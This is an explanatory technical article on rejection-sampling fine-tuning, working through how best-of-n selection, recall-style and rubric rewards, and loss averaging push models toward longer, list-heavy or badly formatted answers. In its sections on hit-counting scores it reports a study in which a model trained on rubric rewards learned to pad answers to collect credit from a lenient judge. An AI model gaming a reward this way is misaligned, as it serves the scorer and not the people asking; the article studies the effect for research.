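# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and why it can produce verbose or badly formatted outputs

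## How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model on a selection of its own answers. The model produces several answers to each prompt, a reward signal scores them, and developers train the model to imitate the highest-scoring one. Developers use RFT late in training. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate good answers, which are expensive because people usually write them by hand. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. RFT only requires judging which answers are better.

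Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its field. It lists OpenAI's WebGPT, an early Anthropic assistant and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the systems that relied on the method. Models trained this way can produce answers that are longer than the question calls for, list loosely relevant points, or miss the requested format. The cause could be the reward signal, the practice of training only on the selected responses, or careless use of a sound method. Which explanation fits depends a good deal on details of the procedure that papers often leave out.

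### One round, step by step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. A round of RFT starts with a set of prompts. The simplest choice is to reuse those from the SFT stage, though Lambert warns that this can cause some overfitting.

The policy then draws $n$ answers to each prompt. It writes an answer one token at a time, and at each position it holds a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A setting called the temperature, $\gamma$, controls how these scores become probabilities:

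$$p(\text{token } i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

Suppose the policy samples from two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. A low temperature therefore produces $n$ similar answers, so the best is little better than the rest. A very high temperature produces odd or broken text.

The next step is scoring. The table below shows four answers to the prompt "In one sentence, why is the sky blue?" The prompt and answers are invented, and the scores come from the first row of a worked example in Lambert's book.

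| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A. Air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Physicists call this Rayleigh scattering. Key factors: sunlight, the atmosphere, the human eye. | 0.7 |
| B. The sky reflects the blue of the ocean. | 0.3 |
| C. Air scatters the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long red ones. | 0.5 |
| D. The sky is blue because that is its colour. | 0.2 |

Selection keeps A and throws the other three away. Developers repeat this for all $M$ prompts and fine-tune the policy on the $M$ survivors with the ordinary next-token loss:

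$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y^*_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y^*_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y^*_i$ for the answer selected for prompt $x_i$, and $T_i$ for its length in tokens. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) gives the same formula for SFT on human-written answers, so the two methods differ only in where the answers come from. The loss does not include the score, so A's margin over C makes no difference once A is selected. Each token in A's unnecessary third sentence counts as much as each token in its correct first sentence.

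The loss normally covers only tokens that the model wrote. *WHALE* (2026), which trains a model together with the software harness around it, excludes user prompts and tool results from the loss. It also divides the summed loss by the number of tokens, so a long answer contributes more terms to the average than a short one.

### Choices that change the result

**The reward signal.** A reward model is a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers usually build one by taking a language model, removing its output layer and adding a layer that produces a single number $r(x,y)$. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred $y_w$ and a less preferred $y_l$, under the Bradley–Terry assumption that

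$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A one-point lead thus corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Reward models make many mistakes. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model using a reward model that agreed with the human label on only 75.48% of validation pairs.

In mathematics and programming, developers can use a verifier, a program that checks each answer against a known correct result. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues did this in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), using GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They generated 100 solutions per question at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded those with a wrong result or a faulty calculation. This kind of verifier gives every correct answer the same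 score, so developers must decide separately which ones to keep. Yuan and colleagues kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. *WHALE* keeps everything its verifier accepts, while the RFT baseline in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) generates five answers and keeps one correct answer at random.

The tie-breaking rule matters, as results from Yuan and colleagues suggest. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved each question correctly about 53 times in 100, with 5.25 distinct solutions on average, and RFT raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model was correct almost 89 times in 100 but found only 2.78 distinct solutions, and RFT did not improve its accuracy. A verifier can also accept solutions that reach the right result by wrong reasoning. Singh and colleagues saw many more of these when they showed a model the correct result in advance, as an earlier method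 had done.

Other reward signals are possible. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) scores a passage of reasoning by how probable it makes the correct recommendation, and rejects passages that don't make it more probable than it is without any reasoning.

Developers choosing five training examples can take the highest-scoring answer to each of five prompts, or the five highest-scoring answers across all prompts. Lambert's full example shows how the two selections differ.

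| Prompt | Scores of its four answers | Best per prompt | Best five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Under the overall rule, prompt 3 supplies two examples and prompt 5 drops out of training. The rule also relies on scores being comparable across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't guarantee, because adding a constant to every answer's score on one prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Choosing answers separately for each prompt avoids this problem.

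The model that Dong and colleagues trained reached a mean test reward of 2.180 with eight samples per prompt and 2.329 with 32. Returns diminish because, by their bound, the gain from selecting the best of $n$ samples grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. Raising the sampling temperature made the output more diverse but lowered the best-of-eight reward, which before training was 3.41 at a temperature of 0.7 and 2.48 at 1.0. Most of that gap had closed after training.

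In the simplest form of RFT, all answers come from the starting model, so they become less like the current model's answers as training proceeds. Online RFT draws each batch from the latest version of the model, which makes the answers on-policy samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on models for mathematics, compared the two forms on two benchmarks. They performed about the same early in training, when the latest version still closely resembled the starting model, but online RFT later did clearly better.

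Running several rounds risks overfitting. Singh and colleagues found diminishing gains after a couple of rounds. They sampled from the latest model but restarted training from the original base model each time. Compared with continuing to train the latest model, this performed about the same on the target task and much better on other tasks. The baseline in *Beyond Reasoning* runs for up to 15 rounds and stops early if accuracy on held-out questions doesn't improve for five rounds in a row.

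Because sampling and training are separate steps, a model can be trained on its own selected answers or on another model's. Dong and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on answers from their larger LLaMA model and obtained a mean reward of 0.739, compared with 0.210 when GPT-Neo learned from its own. Yuan and colleagues pooled solutions from several models and raised the smallest model's GSM8K score to 49.3%. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a version in which a stronger teacher, such as GPT-4, generates all the samples. The student then learns the teacher's length and layout, so this version is a poor test of how RFT affects a model's own style.

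### A family with many names

The literature doesn't name these variants consistently. Singh and colleagues treat most of them as forms of expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first step samples answers and weights them by reward, and the second maximizes the weighted log-likelihood $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$. When the reward is either 0 or 1, the second step is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted answers. The different names mostly reflect how the answers are generated and which ones are kept.

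| Name | Source of the answers | Answers kept | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (2017) | the policy plus a search procedure | the search procedure's output | several |
| STaR (2022) | the policy, one most-likely answer per problem | correct answers, with hints for unsolved problems | several |
| RAFT (2023) | the latest policy | the highest-scoring answer per prompt | several |
| RFT, in the sense of Yuan and colleagues (2023) | an SFT model | every distinct correct solution | one |
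| ReST (2023) | the latest policy | answers above a threshold that rises in stages | several |
| ReST-EM (2023) | the latest policy | correct answers | several, each from the base model |

The name "best-of-$n$ distillation" describes the same idea by its goal, which is to train a model whose single answer is as good as the best of $n$ draws. Dong and colleagues interpret their own method this way, and *LaViDa-R1* (2026), a paper on a model for text and images, lists "Best-of-N self-distillation" among the training objectives it unifies.

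Descriptions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning vary between papers. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) treats it as the same method as RAFT and the "Best-of-N method" and classifies it as offline, but *WHALE* and *Beyond Reasoning* both draw fresh samples from the current model. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, uses "RFT" as an umbrella term that also includes preference methods. A claim that a method "beats RFT" therefore means little unless the reader knows which version was used.

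### Rejection sampling in statistics, and best-of-n at inference

Statisticians use rejection sampling to draw from a distribution $p$ that they can evaluate but cannot sample from directly. They draw a candidate $y$ from a simpler distribution $q$ and accept it with probability $p(y)/(C\,q(y))$, where the constant $C$ is large enough that $p(y) \le C\,q(y)$ for every $y$. The accepted candidates are exact draws from $p$. Lambert applies these terms to fine-tuning, with the distribution of high-quality answers as $p$, the current model as $q$, and the reward model as the filter.

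The mapping is exact only when a verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. The accepted answers are then draws from the policy's own distribution restricted to correct answers. Keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ answers has no fixed target distribution. Whether an answer is kept depends on the other answers sampled, and selection gets stricter as $n$ grows.

Best-of-n at inference uses the same sampling and scoring, generating $n$ answers to every query and returning the highest-scoring one without changing the model's parameters. RFT samples and scores answers only during training, so the fine-tuned model generates a single answer per query. The two methods can behave differently even with the same reward signal, because the fine-tuned model only approximates the distribution of winning answers and applies what it has learned to prompts for which no selection took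 place.

### Llama 2-Chat

The best-known large application is Meta's Llama 2-Chat, from 2023. Meta trained five successive versions with human feedback, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and updated its reward models along the way with new human comparisons. At each stage, the latest model generated $K$ answers to each prompt, the best reward model available at the time scored them, and the top answer became the new training target. Meta sampled only from the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the selected answers, so for them the procedure was distillation.

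Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on samples from the version before it, and some abilities declined. The third version, for example, was worse at composing rhyming lines. Meta then mixed in top-scoring answers from all earlier rounds and reported a considerable improvement, but published no figures. It also found that the best sampling temperature changed during training. For a model that had already been through this training, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when Meta drew 10 to 100 answers.

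Until RLHF-V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. After that, it also applied PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to the model that rejection sampling had produced. Meta described the two methods as differing in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling samples many answers per prompt from a fixed model, whereas PPO samples one answer per prompt from a model that changes after every update. Repeating rejection sampling over several rounds, as Meta did, narrows this difference.

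### The methods that researchers compare it with

**DPO.** Direct preference optimization starts from a common goal in preference training, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures, in units called nats, how far the policy has moved. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. As Liu and colleagues show, the best policy for this goal multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the result to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels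 in the Bradley–Terry formula, where only the difference between two rewards matters, and what remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)$$

Here $d_w$ is the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the preferred answer, the winner, and $d_l$ is the same logarithm for the loser. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training raises the winner's log-probability by one nat and lowers the loser's by one nat, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.598. Unlike RFT, DPO also trains on the loser. The part of its update that lowers the probability of worse answers is its negative signal.

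**Online DPO.** Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which another model or an earlier version may have written. *Beyond Reasoning*, for instance, builds its DPO pairs from the dataset's correct answer and the most frequent wrong answer among 16 samples from the base model. Online DPO turns the same loss into a loop:

1. The current policy draws two answers to a prompt.
2. A reward model, a judge model or a person decides which is better.
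3. A DPO update raises the better answer relative to the worse one.
4. The updated policy draws the next pair.

*Putting on the Thinking Hats* credits OAIF (online AI feedback) with showing that DPO could run on-policy in this way. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), fresh pairs help because they expose ranking errors that fixed comparisons can miss. The same survey notes that online DPO can learn only from answers the policy produces, a limit it shares with RFT. Online DPO differs from basic RFT in both its fresh samples and its use of losers, so comparing the two cannot by itself show which difference is responsible for a better result. Comparing online DPO with online RFT comes closer to isolating the effect of using losers, since both methods use fresh samples.

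Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the dominant algorithm in early large-scale systems of this kind. The policy generates an answer and the reward model scores it, with a deduction at each token for departing from the reference model. A value model predicts how much reward to expect at each point. When the outcome is better than predicted, PPO raises the probability of the tokens involved, and when it is worse, PPO lowers it. PPO also clips each update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its previous value in one step. Dong and colleagues note that PPO typically keeps four models in memory (policy, reference, value and reward), while RFT can load one at a time. This is a large part of RFT's appeal to groups with limited hardware.

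**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, 64 in that work, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For the four answers about the sky, this gives roughly 1.43 for A, −0.65 for B, 0.39 for C and −1.17 for D. GRPO would make A much more likely, C slightly more likely, and B and D less likely, while RFT would train on A alone. The two methods need the same samples and scores and differ only in how they use them. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty directly in the loss.

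### Measuring verbosity and format adherence

Verbosity is length that adds nothing the prompt asked for. Researchers seldom measure it directly and usually report average length instead. Dong and colleagues report averages of 145.4 for their SFT model, 156.2 after RAFT and 127.8 after PPO, and they interpret the longer answers as more detailed. These figures don't show whether the extra length is detail or padding. RAFT did bring the model's average close to that of the answers human raters had preferred in the same dataset, which was 154.2.

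A closer measure of verbosity is the share of an answer's words that a reader could delete without losing anything the prompt requested. The first sentence of answer A provides everything requested in 8 words, so the other 13 of the answer's 21 words are surplus and its verbosity is 62%. A person or a judge model has to decide which words are surplus, so this measure is slower and noisier than a word count. A quicker alternative is to compare answer lengths before and after training on the same prompts, among answers that raters consider equally good.

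Format adherence is simpler, because a program can usually check it. Let $f(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer has the structure that the prompt requires, such as valid JSON, a final line with the result or a word limit, and 0 otherwise. Adherence over $M$ prompts is then

$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(x_i, y_i)$$

The prompt about the sky required a one-sentence answer. Answers B, C and D comply, so adherence among the samples is 75%, but the only answer added to the training set does not comply. Adherence also doesn't measure quality, since B and D comply even though one is false and the other is empty.

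The two measures interfere with each other and with accuracy. A verifier that looks for the result on a fixed final line marks a correct answer as wrong if the result appears elsewhere, so the accuracy score counts a format failure as a reasoning error. Limits on output length have a similar effect. Dong and colleagues allowed 128 new tokens per answer and *DeepSeekMath* allowed 1,024 during training. An answer that reaches such a limit is cut off, perhaps before the closing bracket of its JSON, so a model that has only become wordier can appear to have become worse at formatting.

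## What choosing the best of n does to length, lists and format

Best-of-n selection shifts every feature of the answers that correlates with the score, including features nobody meant to reward. If longer answers tend to score higher, the selected answers will be longer on average than the samples they came from. Developers can work out the size of the shift from a few measurements of their own samples.

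### Length

Suppose rewards for answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution. The reward of the best of $n$ answers is then, on average, $e_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of $e_n$ is 0.56 for two draws and 1.77 for sixteen.

The reward $R$ and the length $L$ also need a joint distribution. If they are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the expected length of an answer is a straight-line function of its reward:

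$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid R=r] = \mu_L + \rho\,\sigma_L\,\frac{r-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. Selection depends on the reward alone, so averaging over winners simply replaces the fraction on the right with $e_n$:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{winner}}] = \mu_L + \rho\,\sigma_L\,e_n$$

If a model's answers to a prompt average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, and the reward has a correlation of 0.5 with length, choosing the highest-reward answer from 16 samples raises the average length by 0.5 × 80 × 1.77, or about 71 tokens, to about 271.

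| Samples per prompt | $e_n$ | Mean length of winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 223 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 257 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 271 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 294 |

Choosing the better of two samples adds 23 tokens. Quadrupling the number of samples from 16 to 64 adds another 23. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, which on these figures would add 62 to 82 tokens or more.

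The normal distribution is a simplification, since lengths can't be negative and often have a long right tail. If the logarithm of length is normal instead, with the same mean and standard deviation for length itself and a correlation of 0.5 between log length and reward, the winners are about 277 tokens long. The result is therefore not very sensitive to the shape of the distribution. It is more sensitive to the assumption that the relationship between length and reward is linear, because if reward levelled off beyond a certain length, selection would stop favouring longer responses past that point. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) found a roughly linear relationship for one reward model.

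Developers also have to measure $\rho$ and $\sigma_L$ within a prompt, because the best answer is chosen only from answers to the same prompt. Length varies more across a whole dataset, where some prompts call for an essay and others for a single word. If the standard deviation were 80 tokens across the dataset but 40 within a typical prompt, the shift would be 35 tokens instead of 71. A correlation across the dataset could also arise solely because essay prompts receive higher scores, in which case selecting the best answer to each prompt wouldn't lengthen anything. Correlations within a prompt do occur, though. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models that grade medical answers, found that among answers to the same question, longer ones generally received better grades.

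Differences between prompts matter if developers keep the highest-scoring answers across the whole dataset. Essay prompts with high scores would then take up more of the training set, and the average answer length would rise even if no individual answer were too long.

By the same formula, a negative correlation between score and length makes winners shorter. This can happen when a verifier scores answers under a token limit and long answers are cut off before they reach a result. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median answer length fell while two models were being trained by reinforcement learning, and suggests that shorter answers may have helped them finish within the limit. The models weren't trained with best-of-n, but the result shows that optimizing a reward doesn't always lengthen answers.

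The additional 71 tokens are not necessarily verbosity, since longer answers may score higher because they contain useful detail. In the least favourable case, quality has no relationship to length, and the score is quality plus a bonus for length. If all three quantities are normally distributed and $\rho$ is 0.5, the score still has a correlation of $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}$, or 0.87, with quality. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is then 1.53 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 1.77 under an unbiased score. Developers would get 87% of the possible improvement in quality along with 71 tokens of padding, and an evaluation that measured only quality would show a clear improvement.

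This is a mild example of a more general problem. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to poor choices, because choosing the highest-scoring answer favors answers whose scores are too high. Sampling more answers makes choosing one of these more likely.

Comparing a run that selects answers by reward with one that selects them at random can separate the effect of selection from everything else that changes during training. The code that accompanies Lambert's textbook pairs its runs this way. He uses the comparison to check whether the reward model improves accuracy, but it would work equally well for length. Random selection is uncorrelated with length, so any difference in output length between the two runs comes from selecting by reward. Any growth in length that both runs share must have another cause, such as the fine-tuning settings.

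### A second round

Suppose developers run a second round after fine-tuning in the first worked perfectly, so the model now reproduces the distribution of first-round winners for each prompt. Its answers average 271 tokens, but their rewards are less spread out than before, because the best of 16 normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 1 for a single draw.

After selection on reward, expected length still rises by 40 tokens for each original standard deviation of reward. A second best-of-16 round therefore adds about 40 × 0.54 × 1.77, or 38 tokens, for an average of 309. The original formula gives the same answer with the updated standard deviation of length (73, down from 80) and correlation (0.30, down from 0.5).

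That calculation treats the rewards of first-round winners as normal, but their distribution has a longer right tail. We can avoid the approximation because the best of 16 answers, each already the best of 16, is the best of 256. The expected maximum of 256 normal draws is about 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, so the second round actually adds about 42 tokens. A third round would add about 32, and growth would keep slowing without stopping because a normal distribution has no upper limit.

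These results depend on the spread of rewards staying narrow. If developers raise the sampling temperature until rewards vary as much as they did at the start, and the correlation with length returns to 0.5, the second round adds the full 71 tokens again. Meta found that an already trained version of Llama 2-Chat needed a higher temperature, which suggests that developers restore some of this variety in practice. Replacing the reward model between rounds can raise or lower the correlation. Fine-tuning also reproduces the winning answers only approximately, so a model's own answers may lengthen by less.

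### Lists and format errors

Some features, such as a bulleted list, are either present or absent. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers contain a list. Suppose also that scores for answers with and without lists both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, but the average is half a standard deviation higher for answers with lists. The size of this gap is invented, but its direction matches *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), which found a preference for lists in several open models that developers use to score answers.

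With two independent samples, both contain a list 16% of the time, and a list necessarily wins. Exactly one contains a list 48% of the time. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the list then wins with probability $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2})$, or 64%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. Writing $p$ for the initial share and $\delta$ for the bonus, the share of winners with lists is

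$$p_2 = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.16 + 0.48 \times 0.64 \approx 0.47$$

For more than two samples, the share requires an integral over the winning score $x$:

$$p_n = n\,p\int \phi(x-\delta)\,\big[p\,\Phi(x-\delta) + (1-p)\,\Phi(x)\big]^{n-1}dx$$

In the integral, $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and the bracket is the probability that any one of the other answers scores below $x$. Solving this numerically gives 57% for eight samples, 62% for sixteen and 68% for sixty-four. A preference that only slightly changes the odds of a single comparison can therefore turn a minority style into the majority style in the training data.

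If the bonus is zero, both formulas return the original share $p$. For example, suppose that 5% of a model's answers omit a required final line and that the omission is statistically independent of the score. About 5% of the winners will then omit the line, whether developers draw two samples or sixty-four. With sixteen samples, nearly every prompt has at least one correctly formatted answer, but the score does not favor such answers.

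The result changes once the score depends on the error. With sixteen samples and normal scores as before, a penalty of half a standard deviation reduces the error rate among winners from 5% to 2%, while a bonus of the same size raises it to about 11%. Developers can unintentionally reward a format error if it tends to occur alongside something the score rewards.

Length limits are the clearest example. Suppose the prompt from the length calculation also sets a limit of 280 tokens, but the limit doesn't affect the score. About 16% of the original answers exceed it. Answers chosen as the best of 16 average 271 tokens, with a standard deviation of 73, and about 45% of them exceed the limit. Answer A about the blue sky fits the same pattern.

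Selection also increases the share of answers that a cap on output length cuts off. If generation stops at 400 tokens, about 0.6% of the original answers reach the cap, compared with nearly 4% of the selected answers. This calculation assumes that truncation doesn't lower an answer's score. A reward model that penalized incomplete answers heavily would remove many of them, and a verifier that checked for a final result would normally reject them.

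### Scores that count hits

The calculations so far assume a link between length and score. Some scoring rules create that link directly. Suppose a prompt asks for the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and the score is recall, the share of the correct items that an answer includes. An answer that names only China, France and Russia scores 3/5, while one that names twenty countries, including four of the permanent members, scores 4/5.

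| Answer | Items listed | Correct items | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Long | 20 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The long answer scores higher on recall, even though sixteen of its twenty items are wrong. The short answer scores much higher on precision, the share of listed items that are correct, and it also scores higher on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

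The reason is easy to see from how each score responds to one more guess. Recall can't fall when an answer adds an item, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth including. For an answer that lists $k$ items, of which $h$ are correct, when there are $c$ correct items in total,

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{k+c}$$

An extra item increases the numerator only if it is correct, but it always increases the denominator. It raises the expected F1 only if its chance of being a new correct item exceeds $h/(k+c)$, which is half the current F1. For the short answer, that threshold is 3/8. If a model is 30% sure of a fourth country, including it would raise the expected recall but lower the expected F1. The calculation assumes that a program can match items exactly and that all correct items matter equally.

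Rewarding precision alone would cause the opposite problem, favouring very short answers that leave out most of what the prompt asked for. An answer that names only China has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33.

Best-of-n can make long lists common in the training set even when the model rarely writes them. Suppose that one sampled answer in ten is a long list with higher recall than any short answer. Among 16 independent samples, the chance of at least one such list is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. A long list wins whenever one appears, so long lists make up about 81% of the training set. This is an extreme case because long lists win every time, whereas the half-standard-deviation bonus in the previous calculation is a much weaker advantage.

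Open-ended questions seldom have a fixed list of correct items, but a rubric can work in much the same way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards in which a language model checks each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Their general formula allows negative weights for undesirable features, but every weight in the datasets they used was positive. The reward then reduces to

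$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This kind of rubric score is weighted recall, so covering another criterion raises an answer's score, and adding a paragraph that no criterion mentions doesn't lower it. Negative criteria penalize only the faults that the rubric's writer anticipated. A criterion such as "contains irrelevant material" could penalize padding if the judge applied it reliably.

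Mahmoud and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. Even with their stronger training judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators who judged without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers became more complete but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct. The recall calculation would predict this, although Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence linking such criteria to longer answers as correlational. Their results support the idea that counting criteria encourages padding, but they trained with GRPO, so the results don't measure how much padding best-of-n would produce.

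Errors in the judge can strengthen the incentive to write long answers. When GPT-4o-mini judged the medical answers during training, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria at the first measurement and 65% later. In about a fifth of the wrongly credited cases across the four training runs, the judge had accepted text that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. Such a judge gives a long answer that touches on many related topics more chances to receive credit than a short one, even if the additional text answers nothing.

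### How the training loss weights long answers

Selection determines which answers enter the training set, but the loss determines how much each one counts. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of openly documented language models, compare two ways of averaging the loss. Take a batch of two answers with $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens, and let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the sums of their token losses. Developers can average over all tokens or over answers:

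$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\ell_1+\ell_2}{n_1+n_2}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell_1}{n_1}+\frac{\ell_2}{n_2}\right)$$

If one answer has 600 tokens and the other has 100, the long answer supplies 86% of the terms in the token average. Averaging per answer gives each answer half the weight, but each token in the short answer then counts six times as much as each token in the long one. In Lambert's similar example, with answers of four and seven tokens, averaging per answer gives a gradient of 0.25 per token in the short answer and 0.14 in the long one, while averaging over tokens gives 0.09 in both.

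Giving a 600-token answer six times the weight of a 100-token answer doesn't necessarily make a model wordier than its training data. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if developers divide the summed loss by the same number of tokens throughout training, minimizing it is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation. A model that fitted the data perfectly would then reproduce the winners' lengths. If half of the winners for a prompt had 100 tokens and half had 600, the model would write each kind half of the time.

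Averaging per answer divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so a perfectly fitted model would instead write the short kind six times as often as the long kind, or 86% of the time. By that comparison, averaging per answer counteracts some of the lengthening effect of selection, which token averaging passes on to the model in full.

In practice, fine-tuning doesn't fit the data perfectly. Lambert and colleagues, for example, trained for two passes over their supervised data, and RFT often supplies only one answer to each prompt. What the model learns from one answer also affects its answers to other prompts, because the same parameters produce them all. The additional weight on long answers can therefore add to the effect of selection. If the 600-token answer is full of lists and headings and the 100-token answer is plain prose, 86% of the token losses in that batch come from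 the formatted answer. The model may then adopt that style on prompts where a plain answer would do.

The experiments in *Tülu 3* don't settle how strong this effect is. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.0 with different loss types and learning rates and compared average benchmark performance, not answer length. They summed the token losses without dividing, which weights all tokens equally, because this generally performed better on their early data mixtures. A developer who switches to averaging per answer to limit verbosity may therefore lose some benchmark performance.

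Averaging per answer removes the sixfold difference only if the software divides each answer's loss by that answer's length before combining answers. Lambert and colleagues found that a widely used training library could change the weighting without the developer intending it. When memory is limited, developers often use gradient accumulation, which processes a batch in pieces and adds up their gradients. The library averaged over the tokens within each piece and then gave every piece equal weight. This is the same as averaging per answer when each piece holds one answer, but if a 600-token and a 100-token answer share a piece, the long one still weighs six times as much.

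Two training runs with the same data and the same nominal batch size can therefore weight long answers differently just because their hardware divides the batch differently. Papers that compare RFT with other methods would need to report how the loss was averaged and the size of these pieces so that readers could tell whether token weighting contributed to a difference in length. Neither setting changes which answers score highest, so the training set in the worked example still averages 271 tokens.

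## The case that the reward causes the verbosity

The simplest explanation for verbose outputs is that the reward favors them. If the reward is too high for long answers, even a selection step that works perfectly will choose answers that are too long. Switching to another training method wouldn't help, because it would maximize the same reward.

A short calculation supports the claim about other methods. For PPO and DPO, the ideal policy is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change. As $1/\beta$ increases, the average length of the policy's answers changes at the rate

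$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(L, r)$$

where the covariance is over the policy's own answers to one prompt. When longer answers tend to score higher, the covariance is positive and stronger optimization lengthens answers. When they tend to score lower, it shortens them.

If length and reward are jointly normal, the average length under this policy is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \mu_L + \rho\,\sigma_L\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\beta}$$

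The formula for best-of-n is the same except that $e_n$ replaces $\sigma_R/\beta$. The reward and the starting model determine $\rho$ and $\sigma_L$, so the method only determines how far the policy moves. Best-of-16 moves it by $\log 16 - 15/16$, or 1.84 nats of KL divergence. At the same KL divergence, the ideal PPO or DPO policy has an average reward 1.92 standard deviations above the starting point, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. In the earlier example of 200-token answers, the ideal PPO or DPO policy would add 77 tokens, and best-of-16 would add 71.

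Real training runs only approximate these ideal policies, so the argument also needs experimental support.

### Length as an easy source of reward

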